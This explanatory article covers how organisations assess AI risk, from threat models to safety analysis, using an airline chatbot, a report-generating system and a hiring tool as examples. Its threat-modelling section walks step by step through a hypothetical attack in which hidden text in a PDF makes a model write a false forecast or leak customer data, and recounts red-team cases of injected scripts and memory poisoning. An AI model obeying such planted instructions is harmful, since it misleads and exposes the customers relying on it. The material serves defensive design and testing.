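# Risk assessment of individual AI applications and organisation-wide AI governance

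## The two levels at which AI risk is assessed

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence assess its risks at two levels. At the application level, a team identifies what can go wrong with one product or internal tool and decides what to do about it. At the organisation level, leaders set the policies, roles, risk limits and checks that apply to every AI system the organisation runs. At a bank, for example, engineers might test whether a new loan assistant leaks customer records, while the board debates whether AI should turn down loans at all.

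The division is older than today's AI. In a 2011 guide, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked federal agencies to manage security risk for the whole organisation, each business process and each computer system. Ron Ross, one of the guide's principal authors, explained that organisations had for decades worked system by system, which left senior managers with a very narrow view. NIST's companion *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) gives the example of connections between systems that can expose a core business function to attack, which someone who assesses one system at a time tends to overlook.

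### The basic terms

The example used below is a fictional airline customer-service chatbot, similar to one in a real case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) classifies the case as a failure of ownership, because the airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity".

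A *model* is the trained component that an application calls. Here it is a language model that the airline rents from a supplier. An *AI application* is a product or internal tool in which one or more models do part of the work, together with its data, software, users and permissions. In this case it is the chatbot with its instructions, its copy of the refund rules and its access to bookings. The *system-in-use* is the application plus the people, workflow and supervision around it. It includes the customers who rely on the answers, the staff who take over difficult chats and the manager who reads the complaints.

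*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that developers put the same model into language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents. A wrong answer does more harm in some of these applications than in others. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) therefore separates severity from risk. A tendency to produce harmful content is a property of the model, and testers can find it before anyone knows what the model will be used for. Risk arises only when a model with that tendency is deployed with real users, real data and a real business process.

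A *threat* is an event, usually caused by an adversary, that would damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, an attacker might slip instructions into a message that make the chatbot reveal another passenger's booking. A *hazard* is a condition in which a system can harm people, property or the environment, with or without an attacker. The chatbot presents a hazard if it states refund rules confidently whether or not they are correct. A *risk* is a possible harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. In this case, perhaps one customer in a thousand buys a ticket because they expect a refund that the airline will not pay.

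Writers on AI often use the three words interchangeably, which Khlaaf (2023) set out to correct in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. In one of her examples, the hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. The product of the two ranks it against other hazards. These inputs are hard to estimate. Khlaaf concedes that there is no settled way to determine the probability of an AI failure, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The security consultancy Shostack + Friends says more bluntly in *Strategy for threat modeling AI* that guidance telling readers to estimate the likelihood of an attack leaves the task to people who may know no more than those who wrote it. Such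 scores are best read as a rough ordering of hazards.

Documents also differ in how they use the term "threat". NIST's 2012 guide includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats, while Khlaaf uses "threat" only for security and treats a threat as one type of hazard.

A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The airline might let the chatbot quote refund rules only from the published policy page, and require staff to approve any promise of money. *Residual risk* is what remains after the controls. For example, the policy page may be out of date when a customer asks. Someone must accept this risk, usually not the people it affects. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities.

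### Four activities with similar names

Threat modelling is the narrowest of the four activities that people confuse. A threat model is a structured account of one system that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, answers four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it has done the job well enough. Teams usually work through these questions with a checklist of attack types such as STRIDE, which dates from 1999. Khlaaf objects that this kind of security work protects a system from its surroundings, whereas safety work protects the surroundings from the system. The chatbot, for example, invented a refund without being tricked by an attacker. A team could include that failure under "what can go wrong", but will miss it if it looks only for attackers.

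In a risk assessment, people judge the things that can go wrong, whether they were identified through a threat model or in some other way. NIST's 2012 guide defines risk assessment as identifying, estimating and prioritising risks. The result is a ranked set of judgements that somebody can act on, but it goes out of date as systems, threats and business processes change.

Risk management is a continuing process that includes the assessment. NIST breaks it into four steps: frame, assess, respond and monitor. In framing, the organisation states its assumptions, its priorities and how much risk it will tolerate. In responding, it chooses whether to accept, avoid, reduce, share or transfer a risk. In monitoring, it checks whether the response worked. The airline assesses risk when it ranks invented refunds above leaked bookings, and manages risk when it also pays for the fix and checks three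 months later whether complaints have fallen.

Khlaaf writes that risk management frameworks are "distinct from risk assessments, yet they are often conflated". One of her examples of such a framework is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which was still a draft when she wrote. The confusion matters in practice because a certificate that a company runs a sound process for managing AI risk gives a customer very little information about whether anyone examined a particular chatbot, or what they found.

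Her wording ties management to the organisation and assessment to the system, but the terms are not always used that way in practice. NIST expects risk assessments of whole organisations as well as of single systems. The European Union's AI Act requires a "risk management system" for high-risk AI systems. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024) describes this as a continuous process through the life of the AI system. Readers therefore have to check whether an activity applies to an organisation or a single system, because its name does not settle this.

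*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes AI governance as keeping an inventory of AI systems, sorting them by risk, matching controls to that risk and monitoring how the systems behave afterwards. This overlaps with risk management, but governance also determines who has the authority to approve or stop a launch and who answers for the result. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the agency's voluntary AI risk framework, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

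### How the levels differ

The table describes an ordinary company. Job titles vary, and in a small firm the same three people may fill both columns.

| | One AI application | The whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | One application with its data, software, users and permissions; in a fuller study, the system-in-use | All the AI the organisation builds, buys or uses, and the policies, roles and processes around it |
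| Question asked | What can go wrong with this system, and what will we do about it? | How much AI risk will we bear, who is responsible for it, and do our checks work? |
| Who does it | The product team, with security, safety and legal specialists | Senior leaders, risk and compliance staff, internal or outside auditors |
| Trigger | A new application or use; a change of model, data or permissions; an incident | A scheduled review; a new law, strategy or major supplier; a run of incidents |
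| Output | A threat model, risk assessment or impact assessment (a study of effects on people), with a list of fixes | An inventory, policies, risk limits, a register of risks with owners, and controls that many applications share |
| Whose loss counts | In a threat model, mainly the system's owner and users; in an impact assessment, the people the system affects | Mainly the organisation itself, unless its leaders or the law add others |
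| Who accepts the remaining risk | A named owner or senior official, within limits from above | Executive leadership or the board |

The two columns can overlap in the last row. At CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer decides whether a system's security and privacy risks are acceptable before the system may operate, so an official with agency-wide duties makes a decision about a single system.

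Some authors count more than two levels. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes separate audits of the company that develops a model, of the model itself and of the applications that others build on it. Iyer adds a layer for engineering managers, who have to decide which team owns an incident and who is called at night. Policy frameworks and lists of attacks leave both questions open. For a company that rents its model, the model usually appears in both columns of the table, as a component of the application and under the organisation's suppliers.

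### Two meanings of "risk"

The question of whose loss counts reflects a disagreement about what "risk" means. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the definition and its notes, including one stating that the effect can be positive or negative. The objectives are normally those of the organisation managing the risk.

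The AI Act defines risk as product safety law does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition leaves out possible benefits. Evas contrasts the two definitions of risk. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, so the Act needs standards that protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that a draft European standard on AI risk management now covers these risks to individuals.

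Suppose the airline also uses a tool to sort job applications, and the tool marks down older candidates. Those candidates are almost certain to be harmed. The airline risks a lawsuit or bad press, but that risk may be small if rejected candidates never learn the reason. An assessor could honestly rate the same tool as high risk for the candidates and low risk for the airline. Conversely, a chatbot that launches six months late threatens the airline's objectives without harming anyone.

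The ISO definition of risk can cover harm to people outside an organisation if the organisation makes it an objective to harm no one. Their protection then depends on a choice by its leaders, whereas the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems no such choice. NIST's AI framework falls between the two. It adapts its definition from ISO 31000 and includes positive effects, but it also lists individuals, communities, society and the planet among those that may suffer harm.

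Many threat models examine one application and count only what its owner could lose. The ISO and harm meanings of risk therefore do not correspond to the organisation and the application respectively.

### Passing at one level and failing at the other

The chatbot could pass its own assessment while the airline carries a risk it can't bear. The chatbot's team may have tested it on thousands of refund questions and arranged for call-centre staff to take over the chats for a day if the supplier's model goes down. The team considers that tolerable, and for the chatbot alone it is. But the airline's rebooking assistant, baggage tracker and complaints tool rely on the same supplier, and their teams plan to fall back on the same staff, so an outage would leave all four tools needing those staff at once. NIST's 2012 guide notes that the worst case for a single risk normally sets an upper limit on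 the estimate of overall risk, but that this limit can fail when several risks materialise together.

Now suppose that the airline has fixed this, with a second supplier and enough staff. The chatbot is listed in the inventory, has a named owner and a signed approval form, and complies with every policy, so it passes every organisation-level check. But nobody has tested its answers about refunds on cancelled trips, and it gives the next customer who asks a made-up refund policy.

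The two levels are connected, and some frameworks cover both. NIST's AI framework calls for policies and an inventory across the organisation, and for tests of each system, including whether its residual risk stays within the risk tolerance. *Auditing large language models* finds that audits at the two levels also depend on each other. Continuous monitoring of an application requires a monitoring plan, which only an audit of the organisation can verify, and the organisation needs findings from its applications to improve its processes.

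People still disagree about whether to focus assessment on the application or the organisation. Pinacho-Davidson would focus it on the application, where harm can be observed and measured, because a customer can rarely see how its model supplier governs itself. *Auditing large language models* calls that choice a false dichotomy, since some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are easier to deal with upstream. Pinacho-Davidson's argument is strong for a company that rents its model, but it concerns only the supplier's governance, and the airline can inspect its own governance.

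## How to build a threat model of one AI application

Teams usually build a threat model by working through four questions, from "What are we working on?" to "Did we do a good job?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack explains that the wording developed between 2006 and 2014 and asks readers not to change it. For example, a team that asks "What are we building?" tends to reopen decisions about everything it has already built. "What are we working on?" limits the discussion to the parts the team is changing.

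*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a real system that processes e-mails from a company's customers and writes market reports for them. The company rents language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud to process the e-mails and their PDF attachments, check for duplicates, prepare customer records and write the reports. The paper describes the system's parts and the threats found with three methods. The example answers below are based on those parts, but the attack and controls are hypothetical.

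### What are we working on?

Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: processes that do something with data, stores that hold it, outside parties that send or receive it, and flows that connect them. The diagram of the report system has 10 processes (3 of which use language models), 7 data stores, 2 outside parties and 27 data flows. Shostack accepts other kinds of drawing as long as they help people from different teams agree on what they are working on.

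Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues focused on four processes that they describe as aided by generative AI, but they counted three language-model processes.

| Process | What flows in | What flows out |
|---|---|---|
| PDF processing | E-mail attachments | Attachment metadata; processing status |
| E-mail processing | Validated e-mails | Processed e-mail data; processing status |
| Record preparation | Customer records | Prepared records |
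| Report generation | Prepared records; authorisation data | Customer reports |

The team then marks trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parts that it trusts to different degrees. One runs between the outside world and the mail intake, because anyone can send an e-mail. Another surrounds the rented model, which processes company data on a supplier's servers. The team should also mark a boundary between different customers' records, and one where a finished report leaves the company.

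Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds a boundary around the code that assembles the prompt, which is the whole text the software sends to the model. Older diagrams lack this boundary. In the report system, the prompt would combine the company's instructions, stored records and text from outside. Once the code has joined them, nothing reliably marks where each part came from.

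### What can go wrong?

Older threat modelling assumes that a program keeps instructions separate from data. When conventional software stores the text of a PDF, that text may be false or too long, but the program will not follow instructions in it. Programmers sometimes mixed the two in database queries, which let attackers run database commands by typing them into a web form. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately.

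Language models have no equivalent remedy. Instructions and data arrive as one stream of text, and any part of it can influence the output. Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to follow text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, calls prompt injection currently unsolvable. He imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her employees' out-of-policy expenses than to argue. If a language model approves claims and there are no other controls, the story gets a stay at the Ritz approved.

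Model outputs vary from one run to the next, so passing a test once proves little. Suppose a hidden instruction works 2% of the time. A team that tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work (0.98 to the power of 50). The team would need about 150 independent tries to be 95% sure of seeing it work at least once.

Suppose a supplier wants buyers to believe that a rival's prices are about to rise. It hides an instruction in its price list, in white text on a white background, that any market report should forecast a 30% rise in the rival's prices. An honest customer e-mails the price list to the company. If the software extracts content from attachments and saves it in the customer's record, the attack could go as follows.

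1. The PDF enters as an e-mail attachment and reaches PDF processing. A person who opens the file sees only a price list, but the model receives the hidden sentence too.
2. The model copies the sentence into the attachment metadata, perhaps as part of a summary. Nothing looks wrong yet, because a summary should reflect what the document contains.
3. The software saves the metadata in the customer's record. The sentence now sits in an internal data store, where later processes treat it as the company's own data.
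4. Record preparation passes it on with the rest of the record.
5. Report generation puts the record into a prompt beside the company's instructions. The model follows the sentence and writes the false forecast into the report.
6. The report goes out under the company's name, and the customer places orders because of it.

A dishonest customer could use the same route to ask for its own report to include other customers' order volumes. The damage would then be a leak of confidential data.

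The attack enters through one part of the system and does its damage in another. If separate teams own the two parts, each could examine its own and find nothing alarming. Shostack nevertheless advises each team to concentrate on its own part, because that is the part it can change. He acknowledges that some threats are visible only in the whole system, but argues that as teams look more widely, anyone can act on a smaller share of the findings. His advice suits software whose parts exchange data in fixed formats. The teams need at least one threat-modelling session together when free text from an outside sender reaches a model several steps later.

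### Lists of threats, and who they are for

Few teams would think of that attack on their own, so they work from published lists of threats. STRIDE, the oldest in common use, covers software in general. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team goes through the diagram and asks which of these could affect each element. For example, could someone forge the sender of an e-mail, or read the store of customer records? These questions still apply to the report system, because most of its processes use no language model. But a team using only STRIDE could miss attacks specific to AI. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, writes that STRIDE's gaps include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from,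 and the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, with attack scenarios and remedies for developers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the August 2026 edition:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
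3. Excessive agency: more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs
4. Supply chain: flaws in models, data or software from others
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks the service
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure: leaks of the instructions and other background text that developers give the model
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the indexes an application uses to find relevant documents
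10. Improper output handling: passing a model's output to other software unchecked

Practitioners' votes alone determined the earlier rankings. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection still came first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work so hard to prevent injection that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it or victims seldom noticed. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the evidence for it is more consistent. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company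 Zenity describes it as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, which are AI applications that plan and carry out actions with tools such as e-mail or a database. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real incident for most entries. For example, the entry on memory and context poisoning cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that changed its behaviour long after the first interaction. The list also covers forged messages between agents, errors that cascade through automated steps, and polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The hidden sentence in the customer's record resembles memory poisoning, so the list is useful even to a team that would not call its software an agent.

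MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim at a given stage) and technique (the method used). Prompt injection, for example, can help an attacker get into a system, stay there or gain more privileges. The catalogue has grown quickly. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) gives 14 tactics and 58 techniques, while an undated page from the training body EC-Council gives 16 and 170. The catalogue is most useful to people who design tests. MITRE (2026) is developing software that lets defenders run such attacks on their own systems, and prompt injection against company chatbots is among the first scenarios.

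Huang introduced MAESTRO in 2025 for security engineers, researchers and developers who work on agents. It divides an agent's surroundings into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The team lists threats for each layer and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) explains that this matters for agents because the model decides which trust boundaries a request will cross while it runs, whereas the designers decide this in conventional software. An attacker can influence the model's decision through the input.

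PHANTOM-B, from July 2026, is Shostack's short list of threats for teams that call a language model, whether they host it or rent it. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He applies it only to the parts of a diagram that involve the model, and applies STRIDE to the whole diagram. For the report system, the team would ask who reads a report before it goes out (over-reliance) and whether the model could invent figures (hallucination). Invented figures can do harm without an attacker. Shostack deliberately left controls out of the list.

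Shostack compared PHANTOM-B with several other tools. The last three columns of the table give his ratings. He did not rate STRIDE or the OWASP list for agents.

| List | What it adds | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Attacks on any part of any software | All development teams | – | – | – |
| OWASP list for language models | Common weaknesses, with remedies | Developers | Low | Medium | High |
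| OWASP list for agents | Failures of tools, memory and cooperating agents | Developers of agents | – | – | – |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and methods | Security specialists and testers | High | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Attacks that cross layers | Security engineers working on agents | Very high | High | Not evaluated |
| PHANTOM-B | Quick reminders, including human error | Teams that call a model | Low | Low | Low |

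These are a competitor's opinions. In his note on the "very high" rating for MAESTRO, Shostack writes that MAESTRO does not follow the four questions, which are his own framework. His low rating for PHANTOM-B's detail is more persuasive because it counts against him. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that a team can apply PHANTOM-B in under an hour and that large cloud companies and banks helped to validate it, but he gives no results.

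Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) also compared Cisco's framework with its competitors in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They judged that neither ATLAS nor OWASP's lists cover harmful content, and that ATLAS does not cover agents and their tools, while Cisco's framework covers everything in their table. The judgement on agents soon looked dated, because by April 2026 Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) described ATLAS as covering agentic systems.

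A small team, such as the one behind the report system, could reasonably start by applying STRIDE to the whole diagram and either PHANTOM-B or the OWASP list to the model's part of it. ATLAS is worth the effort when someone has to design attacks for a test.

### What are we going to do about it?

The company could eliminate the hidden-text attack by no longer processing attachments, or transfer part of the loss to an insurer. Shostack notes that a team may find a feature isn't worth its risk. His example is a company whose sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents, which it must then protect but never uses again.

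If the company keeps attachments, it needs controls that still work after an injection has succeeded. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) attacked Microsoft's own products to find weaknesses. Based on that work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says a team must assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that a model given private information can reveal it.

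Under this rule, the strongest control against the leak is to keep other customers' records out of the prompt. The database should release only the records of the customer who will receive the report, and ordinary code should enforce this using the authorisation data. Telling the model to keep customers' data separate would not be enough. OWASP also advises against using hidden instructions as the only access control, according to SC Media.

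The false forecast needs different controls, because the hidden sentence arrives in the right customer's record. PDF processing could save only fixed fields, such as product codes, dates and prices, and ordinary code could reject anything else. This would keep the hidden sentence out of the record, but the reports would lose any useful free text from attachments. To keep that text, the company can label it as coming from outside and separate it from the instructions in the prompt. Microsoft recommends such labels, but they only reduce the risk, since the model may still follow the hidden sentence.

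Before a report goes out, code can compare each figure with its source, and a member of staff can approve any forecast that has no source. This approval helps only if the person checks the forecast. The company should also log prompts, outputs and the origin of each piece of text, so that it can find other affected reports after an incident. An organisation with several AI applications can share some of these controls across them.

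Some risk remains, because a supplier could openly print a false price in its price list and none of the controls described here would catch it. Someone at the company has to accept that risk or pay for independent price data.

A team with limited time also has to decide which threats to handle first. The usual method multiplies severity by likelihood, as in Khlaaf's example. Microsoft rejects this for very large systems, where a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It suggests ranking threats by severity and using likelihood to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. Microsoft's reasoning about scale doesn't apply to a small company that sends 200 reports a week, where a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once a century. But attacks have no fixed rate, since an attacker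 who finds a sentence that works will use it again, so even a small company has reason to put severity first when it deals with attackers.

Experts disagree about how long teams will need such precautions. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. Shostack thinks the weaknesses of language models are inherent and that the best defences work only some of the time. Buffer overflows became rarer partly because engineers found ways to rule them out by design, although Shostack wrote in 2024 that memory errors still caused many vulnerabilities. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model, so a team designing a system now should plan as if Shostack is right.

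### Did we do a good job?

The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as tickets and fixed them. Shostack later added questions for the people involved, such as whether they would do it again and whether they would recommend it to colleagues, because teams drop a practice that seems pointless. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack sees the appeal of this phrase for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as fewer serious findings in later security tests.

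Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suggests more specific signs of success for AI applications. The team has paired each risk with a clear remedy, limited actions that are severe or hard to undo, and made outputs traceable to the prompt and data behind them. It also discovers misuse through its own monitoring rather than mainly through user complaints.

The most direct check is to attack the finished system. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had done this in more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from these operations that testers should attack the whole application, not only its model. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language for which models have little training data to find the names of internal functions. The team then injected text that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script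 to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this route, because it depended on what the surrounding software allowed.

In another case, a generative AI application that processed video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file and possibly reach the company's internal resources without tricking the model. Microsoft updated the component and cut off its network access. The report system could have a similar flaw in the software that opens its PDFs, and a team that looked only for prompt injection would miss it.

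The red team also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. It recommends starting from the damage an attacker could cause and working backwards to how they could cause it. For the report system, testers could start from the outcome "a customer receives another customer's data" and try to cause it by every route (e-mail, attachment and customer registration). They should repeat each attempt many times because outputs vary.

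Bullwinkel and colleagues draw these lessons from experience. The five cases they describe show that some commercial products have flaws that model tests miss and whole-system tests find, but they do not report how often whole-system tests found such flaws.

### How well three methods worked on the report system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested whether threat-modelling methods designed for AI find the threats that matter. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, and chose three methods. The AI-as-a-Service framework extends STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning. ADMIn organises attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI is software that reads a diagram and suggests threats from several catalogues, including ATLAS. The researchers applied each method to the AI processes and their data flows, and compared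 the results with OWASP's 2025 list. One of the list's ten categories, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply to the system.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Supply chain | No | No | No | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
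| Improper output handling | No | No | No | 10 |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No | 8, as part of hidden context exposure |
| Misinformation | No | No | No | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The best methods found four of the nine categories, and all three missed the same five. They did best on what goes into a model and worst on what happens to its output. For the hidden-text attack, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI would have warned the team about injection and a leak through the customer report, but neither would have prompted the team to ask what happens when a customer believes a false forecast. None of the methods had entries for supply-chain components such as third-party libraries, which is also a serious omission for a company that rents its model.

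Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about the effort of regular use. The developers had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology, which fits the gaps in the table. The developers most valued the findings on prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt a method, they wanted templates, short training, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system.

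The study covers one system at one company, and the researchers decided which findings matched which OWASP category. They counted unclear matches as misses, which may make the methods look slightly worse than they are. A miss also does not mean the system had that flaw, because nobody had a complete list of its real weaknesses. The study does show that a team can correctly follow a method designed for AI and never have a reason to discuss excessive agency, which OWASP now ranks third.

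An earlier test by ThreatFinderAI's developers, reported in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of how the tool works in practice. Four experts modelled the threats to a healthcare platform by hand and found 44, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's catalogue. Seven people with no background in security then used the tool on the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat, though participants still had to discard less relevant suggestions themselves. The tool therefore makes a beginner less likely to overlook a known threat, but it adds sorting work. The test could not show whether the tool helps people find threats that the experts also missed.

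### When the system changes

A common objection to threat models is that they go out of date almost as soon as someone writes them. Leath and Huang call this drift "the real enemy". When a developer gives an agent a new tool, edits its instructions or connects another data store, the old diagram no longer shows what the agent can reach.

A program called TITO scans an application's code whenever a developer proposes a change. It identifies data flows and threats, compares them with the previous version and shows the developer only what the change adds. The team can set it to block changes that introduce critical threats. On a sample agent, TITO took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. It also traced a path, with no permission check, from a user's message through the model to tools that could run commands and read files.

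Leath and Huang built the tool they describe, and they don't report how many threats it misses or how many false alarms it raises. The tool works from code, so it would not detect that a supplier had updated a rented model or that staff had stopped reading reports before sending them. It also leaves people with a lot to decide, since it produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

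Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose using a language model to write the threat model. Their planned tool, ThreMoLIA, would draw on design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data, and would produce a new version of the threat model for people to review whenever the system gains a component. So far they have reported only an early trial, in which they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to analyse one simple application. Newer models would probably do much better, but this would be hard to prove because researchers have no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model. Jedrzejewski and colleagues plan to create one first.

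A team can also keep its threat model current without special software by holding a short session on each change while the change is still in development. For the report system, the team would reopen the threat model when the software gains a new source of text, a new recipient for reports or a new tool for the AI model to use. It would also repeat the hidden-text tests whenever the supplier changes the AI model, even if the company's own code has stayed the same.

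## How to assess the harm one AI system can do to people

Threat models can miss harm that a system does without an attacker, so Khlaaf recommends safety analysis for assessing harm to people. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and rejects everyone near the bottom of the list. The tool marks people down for gaps in employment, so the employer turns away qualified people who stopped work to raise children or because they were ill, even though nobody has attacked the tool and it works as its developers intended.

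Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car with a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits how the car may do this. It must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. For the hiring tool, the system requirement might be to put the best candidates first, and a safety requirement might be that a gap in employment never causes a rejection by itself. Attacks also belong in the safety analysis. For example, an applicant who hides instructions in a CV to rank higher pushes an honest applicant down the list.

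### The conditions in which the system should work

Khlaaf's method starts with an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system should work properly. She takes the idea from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so nobody can assess its risk without knowing where it will drive. The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model, which people can use for almost anything. Khlaaf calls the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate without a stated domain, and wants a separate assessment for each intended use. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

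Her version for AI has five categories. The last column applies them to the hiring tool.

| Category | What it covers | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Applications for office jobs in one country |
| Users and agents | People who build, use or supervise the system, or whose data it processes | Recruiters, applicants, past employees in the training data |
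| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise or spread | CVs, the model, the ranked list on a recruiter's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, race, disability and pregnancy | All of them, including those a CV reveals indirectly |
| Assets | What the organisation must keep secure or available | Applicants' personal data, the recruitment software |

Assessors work through the categories and look for hazards that arise when categories combine. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. Combining "training data" with "race" helps the assessor see that the classifier will miss cancers on darker skin. For the hiring tool, combining "CVs" with "pregnancy" draws attention to the gaps in employment. The categories also require the team to specify what its human reviewers do. Khlaaf warns that developers often mention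 a "human in the loop" without specifying the role, which obscures the risk. A recruiter who reads every rejected application protects applicants much better than one who reads only the top 50.

The employer can also use the domain to tell when its assessment no longer applies, for example if it starts to use the tool for promotions. But some of these limits are hard to monitor. Although a car can detect rain, a hiring tool may not detect that applicants have started to write their CVs with AI. Khlaaf's paper explains the method with examples but does not test whether assessors who use it find more hazards.

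### How to score a hazard

Khlaaf bases her scoring on the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment better known as MIL-STD-882E. This section describes the 2012 text, but GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current.

The assessor chooses one of four severity classes and a likelihood band, then looks up the risk level for that combination. The standard's classes suit weapons better than hiring. "Catastrophic" means death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The standard's definition of monetary loss includes repairs, injury costs and fines, but not a rejected applicant's lost wages. Khlaaf therefore rewrote the classes. Her "critical" class includes discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm,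 and "consequential error to many individuals". The next class down, "major" (the standard's "marginal"), includes consequential errors to a few individuals.

The table shows the standard's risk levels and example likelihood bands. The third column converts each band into the number of people affected out of 20,000.

| Likelihood | Probability | People out of 20,000 | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal (major) | Negligible (minor) |
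|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | 2,000 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | 200 to 2,000 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
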